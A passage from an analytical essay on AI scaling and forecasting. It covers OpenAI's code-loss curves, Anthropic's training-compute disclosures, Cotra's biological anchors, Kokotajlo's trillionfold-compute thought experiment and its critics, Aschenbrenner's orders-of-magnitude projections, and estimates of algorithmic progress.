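GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are a better test of the effect of loss, since neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower and its score is ten points higher. This is only one pair of models, and OpenAI may have improved its other training between them, but the result is what one would expect if lower loss makes a model more capable. The reasoning training that produced o1 added 15.5 points, about one and a half times as much, without a better pretrained model.

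Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Pachocki had proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can monitor AI better. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which was more capable.

The two measures also show progress speeding up at different times. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its public index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for most of that time and then fell steeply. If ability simply followed loss, the index should also have started rising faster in 2026.

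The mismatch could have innocent explanations. The index follows the best model from any company, and OpenAI's lowest losses came late in the year. The index may also hide changes in the speed of progress. dprkay (2026) suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that scores of this kind may be biased towards straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and developers train models with the benchmarks in mind.

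### Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

Kaplan's post also provides the most direct evidence about compute, reporting that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some far less. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, announced the same figure that day. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* quotes him as saying that some of these models advanced the frontier and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms.

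10²⁶ FLOP is five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer starting at GPT-4's level would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three years. Most of the 2026 Claude models used at most a twenty-fifth of that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Willison (2025) posted an account of Anthropic saying this and adding that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars and that future models would be much bigger.

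The accounts of the two statements don't specify whether the count includes reinforcement learning. If it covers only pretraining, and Anthropic uses as much compute for reinforcement learning, the true total could be up to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would not change the conclusion much. The omission could be larger for a model trained on text that a bigger model generated, because a count of the smaller model's own training would exclude the bigger model's training, along with all the failed experiments.

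The statement covers only "most" models, and Anthropic releases several small and mid-sized models for each large one, so its largest models could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP without making the statement false. The disclosure therefore gives no upper limit for Mythos Preview. It also does not show how good the same models would have been with ten times the compute.

McCandlish says outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. If so, anyone who plotted Claude's scores against those estimates would have credited compute with improvements that came partly from better methods. This weakens the argument from past gains at the step that attributes those gains to compute. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

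*dprkay's Shortform* quotes METR, which had taken an unusually close look at Anthropic, as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration in the company's AECI scores. The author points out that this might rule out only a change in the growth rate, not a single jump in compute with Mythos Preview. On the author's reading of METR's graph, such a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits the data quite well.

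Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's confidence about compute deserves some weight because it saw material that others have not, but nobody else can repeat the analysis.

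### Tokenizers, test data and a suspected artefact

thezvi collects several doubts about OpenAI's graph. One concerns tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with about 100,000 different tokens, and GPT-4o used one with about 200,000. A larger vocabulary can cover the same text in fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose a model's losses on a file add up to 90. If the old tokenizer splits the file into 100 tokens, the average loss is 0.90. If the new one needs only 95, the average is 0.95, although the model has predicted the file equally well.

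That artificial difference is larger than the real one between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so the objection is serious for the middle of the curve. If OpenAI did not correct for the switch of tokenizer, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by more than the graph suggests. But an uncorrected switch in 2024 can't explain a fall in loss in 2026. It would make the earlier plateau look flatter than it was, but it wouldn't change the order of the later models if they all use the newer tokenizer.

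Microsoft's model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's, so its loss of 0.819 can be compared directly with OpenAI's results. For other companies, Suleyman suggests using bits per byte, the total loss in bits divided by the size of the text in bytes. If a token of code averaged four bytes, a loss of 0.819 would be about 0.30 bits per byte. Using bits per byte removes the effect of the tokenizer, but companies would still need to test on the same text. Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test set a special case.

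OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. This is less of a problem for comparing models, because they all predict the same code. An unusually difficult file raises every model's loss, so most of the error cancels in the difference between two models' losses. The comparison is still sensitive to differences in training data. If newer models were trained on much more code like OpenAI's, their loss on this test would fall faster than their general ability rises. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 for this reason, and he starts his curve at GPT-3.5.

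Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, consider the problem serious enough to reject loss as a measure when the training data vary. They combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of their loss on a fixed text. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two million times less than GPT-4, so the ratio between these gains may not hold for frontier models. But if data matter anywhere near as much at OpenAI, a change in its training text could account for a good part of the fall in loss in 2026.

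Toby Ord, who had argued that reinforcement learning scales poorly, suspects that the whole graph's shape is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible because there is so little held-out data. Microsoft's result is modest evidence against a fault that affects only OpenAI's models, because another company's model scored within the range of OpenAI's recent ones. It does not rule out a fault common to all recent models, such as training on far more code than their predecessors.

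### Abilities matched to losses afterwards

Even a perfectly measured curve would not show that a given loss produces a given ability. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after seeing both, and emphasises that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss. With so few points, almost anything that changed steadily over the period would line up with the same abilities, and release dates would do so as well as loss does.

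The mathematical results are the hardest to dismiss, because they began abruptly when OpenAI changed models. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account but not that lower loss caused the breakthrough, since everything else was improving at the same time. The new model may also have had more reinforcement learning or written longer chains of thought. A proper test would give base models with losses of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.76 the same later training, the same budget for answers and the same problems. OpenAI could run this test, but it would be expensive.

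Other critics question whether better prediction makes a model more useful. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. A model that predicts code well will also predict the common mistakes in it. Raschka finds it fascinating that loss still correlates so well with how good models seem in practice, but it clearly doesn't for GPT-4o, o1 and o3.

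The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is weaker than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rates, because Pachocki names no ability that anyone could check. Some impressive new ability will probably appear around the time OpenAI reaches that range, whether or not it is related to the loss.

### The unknown floor

Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as it approaches the irreducible loss, and expects smaller reductions near this floor to bring larger gains in intelligence.

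Suppose the lowest achievable loss for OpenAI's code is 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.73 then lowers the total loss by only 4 per cent but halves the avoidable part. If the model's serious mistakes also halve, the effect on long tasks could be large. A model that makes one such mistake per 1,000 tokens on average, at random, writes a flawless 5,000-token program 0.7 per cent of the time. Halving the rate of mistakes raises this to 8 per cent, and halving the rate again raises it to 29 per cent.

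This calculation shows how Pachocki could be right, but it assumes that avoidable loss and serious mistakes shrink together. The remaining avoidable loss might instead come mostly from matters of style, such as where a particular team puts its comments. The calculation also leaves out a model's ability to find and fix its own mistakes.

The claim can't be checked without knowing where the floor is, and nobody knows. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that a tenfold increase in compute removes 30 per cent of the reducible loss. If the fall of 0.028 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 came from such an increase, the reducible loss for GPT-4o was 0.093 and the floor is about 0.81. OpenAI has since reached 0.76, which is below that floor. Either the formula's exponent doesn't apply to this code, or changes in method and data moved the curve, or the estimates of compute are wrong. More points on the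 same graph would not help much unless OpenAI also published the compute and kept the method fixed.

The uncertainty greatly affects the estimate of how much compute the next step would take. The table again uses Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.155, for lack of a better one, and assumes that only compute changes.

| Assumed floor | Avoidable loss at 0.76 | Avoidable loss at 0.69 | Compute needed to get there |
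|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 2.4-fold |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 4-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 41-fold |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 680-fold |

If the floor is low, OpenAI could reach Pachocki's range with a somewhat larger run. If it is high, OpenAI would need several hundred times more compute or much better methods, but by the same reasoning the resulting model would have lost most of its remaining avoidable error. A future slowdown in the curve would be equally hard to interpret, because it could mean either that pretraining could bring little further improvement or that each small improvement had become more valuable. Only separate tests of what the models can do would distinguish the two.

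## Kokotajlo's thought experiment: a trillion times more compute

The published loss curves cover a few orders of magnitude of compute. Forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, often depend on what many more orders of magnitude would do. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who works on AI forecasting, asked what developers could have built in 2020 with a trillion times more compute. He was disputing one number in the best-known forecast of the time, by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

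### The biological anchors report

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) presented a forecast that became known as "biological anchors". In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she concretely defines transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she took reference points, or anchors, from biology. The most extreme anchor is all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. She assumed that our average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time, together performing about 10²⁵ operations a second. Over a billion years, that comes to more than 10⁴¹ FLOP.

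Other anchors start from a neural network about as large as the human brain. The compute needed to train it depends on how many examples it needs and how long each one lasts, which Cotra calls the horizon length. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second. If each example lasts an hour, the same number of examples takes 3,600 times as much compute. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years. She gave the anchors a combined weight of 90 per cent, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were far too low. The median of the resulting distribution is about 10³⁵ FLOP.

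Cotra expected better methods to bring the requirement below 10³⁵ operations, while cheaper chips and larger budgets let developers buy more compute. In Kokotajlo's summary of her assumptions, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, better methods help about as much, and higher spending contributes up to five orders of magnitude. Over 30 years, the price halves 12 times, which is a factor of about 4,100, or 3.6 orders of magnitude. Better methods add another 3.6, and five more from spending bring the total to 12.2, enough to get from GPT-3 to the equivalent of 10³⁵ FLOP by 2050. Her published estimates were a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

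The anchors are easy to criticize. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the computation inside individual nematodes has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that including such a number is a reason to doubt the rest of the method. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The nematode figure therefore does little harm to the forecast, but the forecast then depends on one guess about brains. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard and defends the method as a way to set limits on the date.

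Cotra soon moved her own forecast earlier. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, and her median moved to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). She now thought that automating AI research would be enough for transformative AI, because the resulting systems could then automate everything else, and that short-horizon training might be enough to automate that research. Progress on some benchmarks had also surprised forecasters, and her original estimate of the compute a dollar buys had been nearly ten times too low.

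Her largest error was about algorithms, on which she admitted she had done "very little research". Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year, while her model implied 3.6-fold.

### Five projects for 10³⁵ FLOP

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagines that a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer 12 orders of magnitude faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have the same ideas as they actually had up to 2020, but a project that used 10²³ FLOP, like GPT-3, can use 10³⁵. He asks how likely transformative AI would be by the end of 2020, which is the same as asking how likely it is that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020. He estimated Cotra's answer at roughly 50 per cent by measuring her graph with a ruler, and gave 90 per cent as his own.

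He supported it with five projects that developers could attempt.

| Project | What developers would do | Compute | Main evidence in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Train a brain-sized network on 30,000 video games, then on text, images and video | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for the games | DeepMind's AlphaStar; larger language models need less data |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a giant language model, then evolve organisations made of its copies | 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP for training, 1.5 × 10³⁵ for evolution | Loss curves and GPT-3's test scores |
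| Crystal Nights | Evolve intelligent creatures in a virtual world | 10³⁵ FLOP, against 10⁴¹ for natural evolution | The speed of animal breeding |
| Skunkworks | Search for engineering designs in very detailed simulations | 10¹² times an ordinary simulation | Antennas designed by an evolutionary program |
| Neuromorph | Simulate brains and select those that learn | 10³⁵ FLOP | Detailed models of single neurons |

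AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train and has about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses. Kokotajlo imagines a version ten million times larger, roughly the size of a human brain, and assumes it could learn to play StarCraft as well as the original with at most 10³⁰ FLOP. Repeating this training for 30,000 different games would take 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which he rounds down to 10³⁴. He hopes such a network would learn general skills instead of a separate strategy for each game.

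GPT-7 would have 10¹⁷ parameters and learn from 10¹⁷ pieces of text, audio and video. Users would then build a library of functions that have the model split a question into parts, search the web or check a fact. Kokotajlo calls combinations of these functions bureaucracies. Each bureaucracy would call the model 100 million times, which would take about three years at one call a second. Developers would run 50,000 bureaucracies, copy the best and repeat this for 50,000 generations.

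Training and evolution together would need 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, twice the project's computing budget. A commenter also pointed out that running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, where Kokotajlo counted six, and that he allowed only one token per call. If a call takes 100 tokens, evolution would use 5 × 10³⁶ FLOP, 50 times the whole budget. Developers could run fewer generations, but nobody knows how many the project needs.

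Crystal Nights would have to be a million times more efficient than natural evolution. Kokotajlo estimates that starting from large-brained land animals might save one or two orders of magnitude. The rest would have to come from shortcuts such as breeding directly for intelligence and reducing how much food large brains need.

In Skunkworks, each simulation gets a million times more compute, and a program tests 1,000 variants of a design over 1,000 generations. The precedent is a pair of antennas evolved for a NASA spacecraft, which were 93 per cent efficient, compared with 38 per cent for the conventional pair.

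In Neuromorph, researchers would scan a brain, fill in the missing details at random and see whether the resulting simulation learns anything. The neuron model needs 1.2 million operations a second, so a whole brain needs about 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 10²⁵ for a simulated year, rounded up. The available compute would be enough for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

If each project had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. But the chances are not independent, because a single obstacle, such as a shortage of data, could stop several projects at once.

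### How the answer changes the date

To work out how the disagreement affects the forecast dates, Kokotajlo supposed that someone answers 80 per cent instead of 50. He kept the shape of Cotra's distribution below 10³⁵ FLOP but multiplied every probability there by 1.6, taking the extra 30 percentage points from the probability above 10³⁵. Cotra's old 30 per cent mark becomes the 48 per cent mark, so the new median is just above it. In Cotra's model, developers reach the new median shortly after 2040 and the old one shortly after 2050. Kokotajlo's own answer of 90 per cent makes the factor 1.8 and moves the median slightly earlier, to Cotra's old 28 per cent mark.

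This method leaves a sudden drop in probability at 10³⁵ FLOP. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that 10³⁵ is enough should probably let the curve decline before that point, which would make the median earlier still. By comparison, Kokotajlo found that assuming that chip prices keep falling at their historical rate moved Cotra's median only to about 2045.

### The scaling trends behind the projects

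Most of the post describes what developers would do, and very little argues that the projects would work. Kokotajlo gave that argument later, in an exchange with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had thought the post relied on the feeling that a trillion is a lot. Kokotajlo answered that a trillion was just a number to him, and that the scaling trends researchers had already measured persuaded him. He argued that the systems look very capable if those trends are extended to OmegaStar or GPT-7, and that new phenomena such as few-shot learning, which had appeared along the way, would probably grow stronger. He conceded that he had not spelled this argument out anywhere, even to his own satisfaction.

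On this account, Amp(GPT-7) has the best support. Kokotajlo expected GPT-7's loss to be about a quarter of GPT-3's, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives 27 per cent. But Hoffmann and colleagues' formula includes a floor below which loss cannot fall, and it gives a drop of only 14 per cent, from 1.98 to 1.70. That drop would still remove about 98 per cent of GPT-3's avoidable error, the part above the floor. This only partly supports his argument, because GPT-7 would predict text almost as well as any model could, but if it were still not transformative, more pretraining of the same kind would hardly help.

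The support for OmegaStar is weaker. Researchers had shown that larger language models learn from fewer examples, but Kokotajlo admits that this may not hold for AlphaStar's design, and some people told him that larger networks of that type might do worse. He also had no measured trend for how well skills carry over between games. The other three projects depend on analogies with breeding, engineering and the brain rather than on extrapolation from a machine-learning curve, so the argument from scaling supports one project well and a second one partly.

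Carlsmith also worried that people could have reasoned this way in any earlier period. Kokotajlo replied that before about 2010 they would have had no scaling trends to extend, and that compute for AI was then growing by only one or two orders of magnitude a decade. This is a fair answer for the two projects that use scaling trends, but Kokotajlo agreed that Skunkworks and Neuromorph fare poorly against Carlsmith's objection.

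### Large inputs, unspecified results

A long critical comment on the post praised its question but criticized its examples. Forecasters usually start from a technology and ask how much compute it needs. Asking what a given amount of compute could do is a useful check, because there may be an easier way to get the same result. But the commenter complained that the five projects describe only inputs, leaving readers to conclude for themselves that the output would be extraordinary. Skunkworks, for instance, amounts to the claim that more compute would be useful for engineering simulations.

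The commenter then scaled Amp down. With the compute that went into GPT-3, developers could have evolved 1,600 bureaucracies for 1,600 generations, with each bureaucracy working for about a day at one call a second. That also sounds like a lot, but nobody had done it. Without results from the smaller version, we can't tell whether 50,000 generations are plenty or far too few.

Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He said he could have argued from scaling laws that the systems would be transformative, but had left that argument out for lack of space and because he was uneasy about publishing designs for very powerful AI. He had hoped critics would explain why a particular project would fail.

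Rohin Shah, an AI-safety researcher, did so for Neuromorph. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms, for a day each, takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which cost about $3 at the time, so if the method worked, someone should already have produced a convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, since their genes can specify each neuron individually, and that he wanted a working brain, not a faithful copy. Shah answered that even if worms were a hundred times harder to simulate, the price would be only $300. Kokotajlo still gave Neuromorph more than a 50 per cent chance, though he ranked it last of the five. Shah's argument is stronger, because the worm suggests that researchers lack knowledge of the details, which the Compute Fairy doesn't provide.

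### What 12 orders of magnitude imply about six

Nobody will have 10³⁵ FLOP soon, so the practical question is how likely a much smaller increase is to be enough. In a review of the post, one researcher compared Kokotajlo's argument to showing that a project could succeed with a trillion dollars, which gives no reason to think it would succeed with a million.

Kokotajlo replied with the example of someone who has no idea how much steel a new bridge needs and might consider anything from a hundred to a billion tons. If they learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, they should drop the larger figures and spread the probability of those figures over all the smaller ones. In the same way, someone who becomes convinced that 12 orders of magnitude are probably enough should raise the probability of every smaller amount in proportion.

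Another participant used two coins to show that this doesn't always work. The score is 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the score is 2 when the second coin is heads and 3 when it is tails. The probabilities start at 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Learning that the second coin is heads rules out a score of 3. Spreading that 25 per cent over the other two scores in proportion would raise the probability of a score of 1 to 67 per cent, but the correct figure is still 50 per cent, because the coins are independent. Similarly, someone might think that six orders of magnitude will be enough only if a surprising new effect appears, and the five projects are no evidence about whether one will.

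The choice of rule affects the estimated chance that six orders of magnitude are enough. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance that six or fewer will be needed, 30 per cent that between six and 12 will be, and 50 per cent that more than 12 will be. After reading the post, they raise the chance that 12 are enough to 80 per cent. The chance that six are enough rises to 32 per cent if they scale up both lower ranges in proportion, but stays at 20 per cent if they treat the post as evidence only about the range from six to 12.

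Kokotajlo conceded that the evidence need not affect all possibilities equally, but he had a second argument. Someone who gives an 80 per cent chance that 12 more orders of magnitude would be enough, and very little chance that six would be, must think that the number needed lies in a narrow band and is far more likely to be 11 than 13. He called such a distribution overconfident and thought that anyone who gives 80 per cent to 12 should give at least 25 per cent to six. The reviewer disagreed, arguing that if so much compute failed, something fundamental would be missing, so a thirteenth order of magnitude would add little. The floor on loss supports the reviewer, at least for GPT-7, since almost no avoidable error would be left to remove. But it doesn't show that the probability should be concentrated just below 12, because most of that error disappears well before 12.

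### Broken trends and missing data

After hearing objections, Kokotajlo lowered his answer from 90 to 80 per cent. He gave a 15 per cent chance that the scaling trends would break in a way that defeated the projects built on large trained networks, and a 30 per cent chance that the other projects would then fail as well, so he subtracted about 5 points for both happening. He subtracted another 10 for the possibility that a model can learn long tasks only from long examples, as some of Cotra's anchors assume, and 5 for problems nobody had thought of. His example of a ten-year shift therefore matches his revised answer.

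Carlsmith pointed to evidence that some trends were already weak. DeepMind had found that larger versions of its language model Gopher did little better than smaller ones at mathematics and logic, and sometimes did worse. Models have since become very good at mathematics, but much of the improvement came from the reinforcement learning behind o1 and its successors, which goes beyond the methods of 2020.

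The fairy also supplies no data. In the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a reader compares the 22 trillion data points that Cotra's median transformative model needs with an estimated 3.2 trillion tokens of public text. That estimate was too low, since Meta later trained LLaMA-3 on 15 trillion tokens, but GPT-7 would need almost 7,000 times as many tokens as LLaMA-3. Video and audio would supply some of these, but nobody has shown that they would improve reasoning as much as the same amount of text.

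Hoffmann and colleagues' results raised the data requirement further. Cotra had assumed that a network 1,000 times larger needs about 250 times as much data, but under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule it needs 1,000 times as much. Another commenter argued that the same results could shorten timelines. An animal can get more data only by living longer or sensing faster, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would be if data were easier to get. A smaller network trained on more data might then match a person.

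Simulated environments have a similar problem. An aerospace engineer commented that a lack of experimental data often limits his work, for example data on how fuel moves in a tank in zero gravity. More compute does not correct a simulation based on the wrong physics. Kokotajlo agreed that this could undermine Skunkworks. He was less worried about Crystal Nights, where the virtual world has to be complex but need not be accurate.

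### How far the largest runs have come

Grok 4's training run, the largest on Epoch AI's list, used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3's (3.2 orders of magnitude more). If the guess of 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos Preview is right, its run used 3.5 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's. A run of 10³⁵ FLOP would use 200 million times as much compute as Grok 4's. Conventional chips may never reach that scale. One commenter on the post calculated that 10³⁵ operations would use about 19 times the annual electricity generation of the United States, even at the theoretical minimum energy per operation.

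These runs do test the trends Kokotajlo relied on. He and Carlsmith agreed that the GPT scaling trends would probably continue for a few more orders of magnitude, and the results for GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview suggest that they did. Companies have also built part of Amp at a much smaller scale, as language models that search the web and write their own programs.

The lack of transformative AI so far is only weak evidence against the claim that 12 more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough. Carlsmith gave a 25 per cent chance that six orders would be enough and 65 per cent that 12 would be. If his 25 per cent is spread evenly, the first 3.2 orders account for 13 points of it, and ruling those out lowers his probability for 12 orders from 65 to 60 per cent. Effective compute is a stronger test, because six years of 10.7-fold annual growth add up to about six orders of magnitude.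 Ruling out the whole 25 per cent would lower his probability to 53 per cent. Even this assumes that a system able to transform the economy would already have had time to do so.

The real record also differs from the hypothetical because methods have changed since 2020. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that reasoning models changed how ability scales with compute, the sort of shift Cotra's critics had predicted. Astral Codex Ten considers the change too small to count as a new paradigm. Either way, the models of 2026 are better than those that 2020 methods would have produced with the same compute, so their abilities don't show what scale alone would have achieved.

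Kokotajlo made one claim that we can soon check. He was confident that transformative AI would arrive by 2030 if six orders of magnitude are enough with the ideas of 2020, and he thought it probably would if eight are enough. If it has not arrived by then, his reasoning implies that six were not enough, but the other six of his 12 would remain untested.

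## Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude, and the share due to algorithms

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considered a 100,000-fold increase in compute, far smaller than the trillionfold increase Kokotajlo asked about. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that he expected a leading developer to reach that factor by the end of 2027, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant a system that can do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer.

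### The sum

Aschenbrenner measures progress against the four-year jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compares to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student. He counts the orders of magnitude of effective compute that went into that jump and projects how many more will follow. He also expects gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, tools and training on human feedback, that let a model use abilities it already has.

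| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs, perhaps 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute in all | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling (not counted in OOMs) | From base model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

Aschenbrenner estimates that compute and algorithms each contribute about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, a factor of 3.2. His best guesses for the two add up to four OOMs, one short of his total of five. They reach five if someone builds the $100 billion cluster he calls plausible, or if one counts from GPT-4's release in March 2023, which gives almost five years of growth. Five OOMs would cut a three-month training run to little more than a minute.

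Aschenbrenner's figure for algorithms comes partly from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result fell by about 0.5 OOMs a year from 2012 to 2021. He also argues from the fact that GPT-4 launched at about the same price per token as GPT-3. The cost of running a model depends roughly on its number of parameters, which should grow by half as many OOMs as training compute. If the cost stayed flat, better algorithms must have supplied about half of the increase in effective compute. He rightly calls this calculation naive, since prices also reflect profit margins and cheaper ways of serving customers.

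Aschenbrenner doesn't put a number on unhobbling in his sum, though he thinks it matters about as much as the other two factors. On a set of METR's tasks, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5 per cent of the time, the released version 20 per cent, and a version with better post-training and tools nearly 40 per cent. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and to correct themselves over much longer chains of thought. This became the essay's most successful prediction when OpenAI announced o1 a few months later.

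Aschenbrenner saw a shortage of data as the main risk. A large public copy of the web holds about 30 trillion tokens after deduplication, only twice what Meta used for LLaMA-3, and repeating text stops helping after about 16 passes. He guessed that developers would overcome the shortage with synthetic data and self-play, reasoning that deep learning had overcome every earlier obstacle.

Progress on the MATH benchmark, which Aschenbrenner counts as a defeat for the sceptics, suggests they were at least partly right about the need for new methods. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, the 2021 paper that introduced the benchmark, said that scaling alone would be impractical and that strong results would need new algorithms. The paper underestimated the speed of progress, as the best score rose from about 5 to 50 per cent in a year. But the model that reached 50 per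 cent, Google's Minerva, did so by making 64 attempts at each problem and taking the most common answer.

### Do equal steps in compute give equal steps in ability?

The forecast depends on the next five OOMs improving models roughly as much as the last five did. Comparing models to schoolchildren can't test this, because nobody can say whether the step from preschool to primary school is as large as the one from primary school to the top of high school. Loss doesn't settle the question either, since it falls by less with each OOM.

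Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a better test. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The fit uses no information about compute or dates. When the researchers then compared capability with training compute, they found a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale:

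C = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is training compute in FLOP, k is the effect of compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a generation share a training recipe. The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability.

OpenAI's models provide a rough check on this slope. GPT-4 has a capability score of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. GPT-4.5 took about ten times GPT-4o's compute and scored 0.32 units higher, which is close to the slope's 0.39. But GPT-4.5 was also newer, so better methods may have supplied part of the gain.

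Each OOM of compute therefore adds roughly the same amount on this scale, at least for averages over many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that capability, C, predicts METR's time horizon fairly well, with the horizon in minutes close to e^(3.69C − 4.58). On this fit, each OOM of effective compute multiplies the horizon by about four, so later OOMs add far more hours than earlier ones. Five OOMs would take GPT-4 from under four minutes to about 78 hours, or two working weeks.

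The estimate of two weeks is fragile because k is uncertain. The value of k was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Five OOMs lead to a horizon of 10 hours with the lower value and nearly eight working weeks with the higher one.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a formula to hundreds of past models and estimated that methods became about 22,000 times (4.3 OOMs) more efficient over roughly ten years. Compute grew by about seven OOMs in the same period, which is 62 per cent of the combined gain in OOMs. This is in line with Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that larger scale had produced about two-thirds of the decade's improvement in language models.

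This method does not easily separate the effects of better algorithms from those of more compute, because the models with the best algorithms usually also had the most compute. According to a later critique, correcting for this could reduce the estimated gain about tenfold.

Ho and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by estimating k first, from models that shared a method, and attributing to b whatever k could not explain. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year, though the plausible range for that factor is 1 to 50. If k is small, added compute explains little of the observed progress, and the method attributes most of it to algorithms.

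Other estimates look closer together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three. The estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies that the required resources halve every eight months, a guess by Dario Amodei implies every six months, and the figure in *The Price of Progress* implies every seven and a half months.

| Estimate | What falls or improves | Yearly factor |
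|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Training compute for a given performance | 3.2 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training compute for a given performance | 2.8 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a benchmark score on open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3 |
| Amodei | Algorithmic efficiency in general | 4 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given combined score | 6 (range 1–50) |

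The agreement among the first four rows is weaker evidence than it seems. Aschenbrenner relied partly on the research behind the second row, and the third row measures the cost of using a model, which can fall while the cost of training one stays the same.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

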